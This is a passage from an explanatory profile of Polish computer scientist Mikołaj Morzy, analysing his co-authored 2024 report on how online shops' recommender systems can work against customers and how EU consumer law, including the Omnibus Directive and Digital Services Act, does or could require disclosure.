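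His fullest public argument about AI concerns online shopping. In a short technical report in Polish, *Nie pozwól algorytmom rządzić Twoim koszykiem* ("Don't let algorithms rule your basket"), Morzy, Sobieraj and Sikora (2024) argue that European consumer law overlooks recommender systems, the software that chooses which products to show a shopper. The opinions are joint. Morzy is the first author, and his co-authors, Mirosław Sobieraj and Sebastian Sikora, work for Trol Intermedia, a company in Wronki.

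The three had built a shop recommender between 2018 and 2020 with EU regional funding. Morzy had been publishing on recommendation since 2005, according to the publication list *Mikolaj Morzy*, which includes a 2019 article on how emotions influence people's choice of news.

Their recommender treats each piece of customer data as an "event". An event can be an action, such as putting a product in the basket, or a fixed fact, such as being vegetarian. The system builds on an existing method, Correlated Cross-Occurrence, which finds events that occur together more often than expected by chance.

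Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop, 100 of them look at coffee grinders and 200 buy coffee beans. If the two were unrelated, about 20 would do both. If 80 do both, looking at a grinder is a good sign that someone will buy beans, so the shop suggests beans to visitors who look at grinders. The system can use many kinds of event in this way, and its settings determine how much weight each kind gets.

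The shop then adds "business rules", which filter or reorder the suggestions. Some of these protect customers, such as a rule against recommending alcohol to minors. But a shop can also write rules that favour its own profits. For example, a customer might have an 8% chance of buying a cheap coffee that earns the shop 2 złoty, and a 5% chance of buying an expensive one that earns it 6 złoty. On average, showing the cheap coffee earns 0.16 złoty and showing the expensive one earns 0.30. A shop that ranks by profit will therefore promote the coffee this customer is less likely to buy.

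Customers can't easily tell which rule produced a recommendation. A box labelled "Recommended for you" may draw on their own purchases, while a nearly identical box labelled "Other customers also bought" draws on other people's. Morzy and colleagues point out that the second box may use only purchases by customers the system considers similar. If it judges similarity by age or sex, the suggestions may just repeat stereotypes.

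They also warn about false messages such as "Only 1 left", and about shops that promote high-calorie food to people with eating disorders. They offer no data on how often any of this happens, but they have written business rules themselves, so they are well placed to say how easily a shop could do it.

The report concentrates on groceries. Online sales made up only 1.5% of Polish food sales at the end of 2022. The report's forecast was 2.7% by 2027, with a much higher share in the biggest cities, possibly above 10% by the end of the decade.

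### What the Omnibus Directive requires

The Omnibus Directive is an EU consumer protection law from November 2019. As Morzy and colleagues describe it, online sellers must tell customers:

- the full price, including extras such as delivery, and the earlier price of anything on sale
- the product's main features, the warranty terms, and how to complain or return it
- which products appear in a prominent place because somebody paid for it
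- the main factors that decide the order of search results

It also prohibits sellers from secretly commissioning reviews of their own products or publishing only the good ones. (The report describes the earlier price as the lowest in the past six months, but the directive's usual period is 30 days. Some of the other duties, such as accepting returns within 14 days, come from older EU laws.)

The rule on search results is the closest to what the authors want for recommendations. Many shops sort results by "relevance", a neutral-sounding name for a formula that, the authors write, may include the shop's profit margin, its remaining stock and perhaps a dozen other factors. They conclude that a shop can no longer sort by "relevance" without explaining what it means.

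But this rule applies only when a customer searches for something. Morzy and his colleagues noticed the gap because their team was adapting shop software to the directive while also writing rules for the recommender. They argue that a recommendation is a search started by the seller, so a shop that has to explain its search results should have to explain its recommendations too.

The comparison is fair, and in one respect the case for explaining recommendations is stronger. Someone who searches for coffee can see whether the results are coffee, but someone who gets suggestions without asking has no request to compare them with.

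However, the gap is narrower than the report suggests. According to the report, the directive prohibits false information about products, and "Only 1 left" is false information wherever it appears on the page. The report also doesn't discuss the Digital Services Act, another EU law, which began to apply to most online platforms in February 2024, the month of the report. The act requires platforms, including marketplaces with many sellers, to state the main factors behind their recommendations, but exempts small platforms.

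An ordinary shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform in this sense, so Morzy's team is right that it doesn't have to disclose its criteria. The Omnibus rule on search results doesn't cover such a shop either, because it applies only where customers can search the products of different sellers. Extending that rule to recommendations would add little for marketplaces and nothing for ordinary shops. The EU would have to write a broader rule to protect customers of the kind of shop the team had in mind.

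### Would disclosure help?

The report mainly proposes that shops tell customers what criteria their recommendations use, and that every recommender pass an ethical assessment. It also proposes letting customers adjust their recommendations and limit the data used to make them.

Disclosure would help much more with some of the harms they describe than with others. The table covers the report's four main scenarios.

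| What the shop does | Would disclosure help? |
| --- | --- |
| Shows meat or sugary food to a vegetarian who has asked to avoid sugar | Hardly. She can already see the problem, and needs the shop to respect her settings. |
| Promotes strong alcohol to an adult because the margin is high | Hardly, if he has a drinking problem. Knowing the reason doesn't remove the temptation. |
| Promotes one supplier's goods although it stocks cheaper equivalents | Yes. She knows to look for the cheaper ones. |
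| Promotes goods it has too many of over better matches | Partly. He can discount the suggestion, but still has to find the better match. |

Disclosure works best when the harm to customers is a worse deal and they have time to compare offers. It is least helpful to the people the authors worry about most, who can understand an offer but struggle to resist it.

Even an honest disclosure can be uninformative. Two shops could say they consider past purchases, popularity and profit margin, even if margin counts for 5% of the ranking in one and 50% in the other. The Omnibus rule on search results partly deals with this by requiring sellers to give the relative importance of the main factors. A rule for recommendations would need the same requirement.

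The ethical assessment could reveal harms that disclosure can't. An auditor could create 100 test customers who say they are vegetarian and count how often the shop offers them meat. Morzy and colleagues suggest either a standard benchmark of this kind or a documented internal study using data from the shop's own field. The internal study is a much weaker option because the shop would be assessing itself. They also don't propose who should check the study or what should happen to a shop that fails.

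Eating disorders and addictions are harder to test for. Few customers tell a grocer about them, so the shop would have to infer this sensitive health data from purchases. That conflicts with the paper's other aim of letting customers limit what the system knows. A simpler solution would be to stop promoting certain products, such as strong alcohol, to anyone who hasn't searched for them. This needs no health data, although it would also affect customers who have no problem with alcohol.

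The technology has changed since the team finished its recommender in 2020. Shoppers can now ask a chatbot what to buy, and it may answer with a persuasive explanation written for them personally. The team's question about whose interests a suggestion serves applies to chatbots too, but it is harder to list the criteria a large language model uses than those of a system whose weights and rules a shop has set itself.

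### The case against stricter rules

Online shops use recommenders because they have more products than anyone can look through. *Implementation of Recommendation Algorithm based on Recommendation Sessions in E-commerce IT System* (2024) describes them as a way to help people decide when there is too much information to use effectively. A shop with 20,000 products has to put something on the first page, and without personal recommendations a vegetarian would probably see more meat, because most customers eat it. Morzy and colleagues accept that recommenders are useful and call for a balance between innovation and protection.

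Ordinary shops also steer their customers. Supermarkets put sweets beside the tills and sell off surplus stock without an ethics audit, and the authors themselves compare suggestions in an online basket to products beside a till. Their example of overstocked goods is therefore weak. Promoting surplus fresh food may even prevent waste.

The best answer to this objection is that recommenders can personalise what they offer. A supermarket shows everybody the same chocolate, but a recommender can learn that one customer buys chocolate late at night and offer it to her then. This is a good reason for special rules about targeting people's weaknesses, but a weaker reason to audit every recommender, including a small shop's list of bestsellers. The cost of audits would fall most heavily on small shops.

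### His place in the Polish debate on AI

Morzy has no documented public position on whether people could lose control of AI, how governments should regulate it outside online shopping, or how schools should respond to it.

Other Polish computer scientists and mathematicians have discussed such questions in the national media. In September 2026, the weekly magazine *Polityka* published *Czy AI nas zabije?* ("Will AI kill us?"; Czarnecka, 2026), an interview with Piotr Sankowski, who co-wrote the VARSHAP paper on feature attribution with Morzy. The interview covered media hype about AI and Europe's slow progress, and included a warning that people can already use AI models quite effectively to attack computer systems. Morzy does not necessarily share these views.

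Marcin Marciniak, a dean at the University of Gdańsk, was more dismissive of the dangers. In naTemat.pl's *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?* ("Will AI take control of the world?"), he said that warnings about destructive AI usually appear just before a company releases a new model. That timing may be a reason to suspect the companies' motives, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong.

Morzy's documented audiences are smaller and mostly local: a meetup community, TEDx events, and a panel at his own university where a visitor gave the main talk. Falling Walls listed him as an attendee rather than a speaker. This evidence suggests he is well established as a speaker in Poznań but much less prominent nationally as a commentator on AI than Sankowski.
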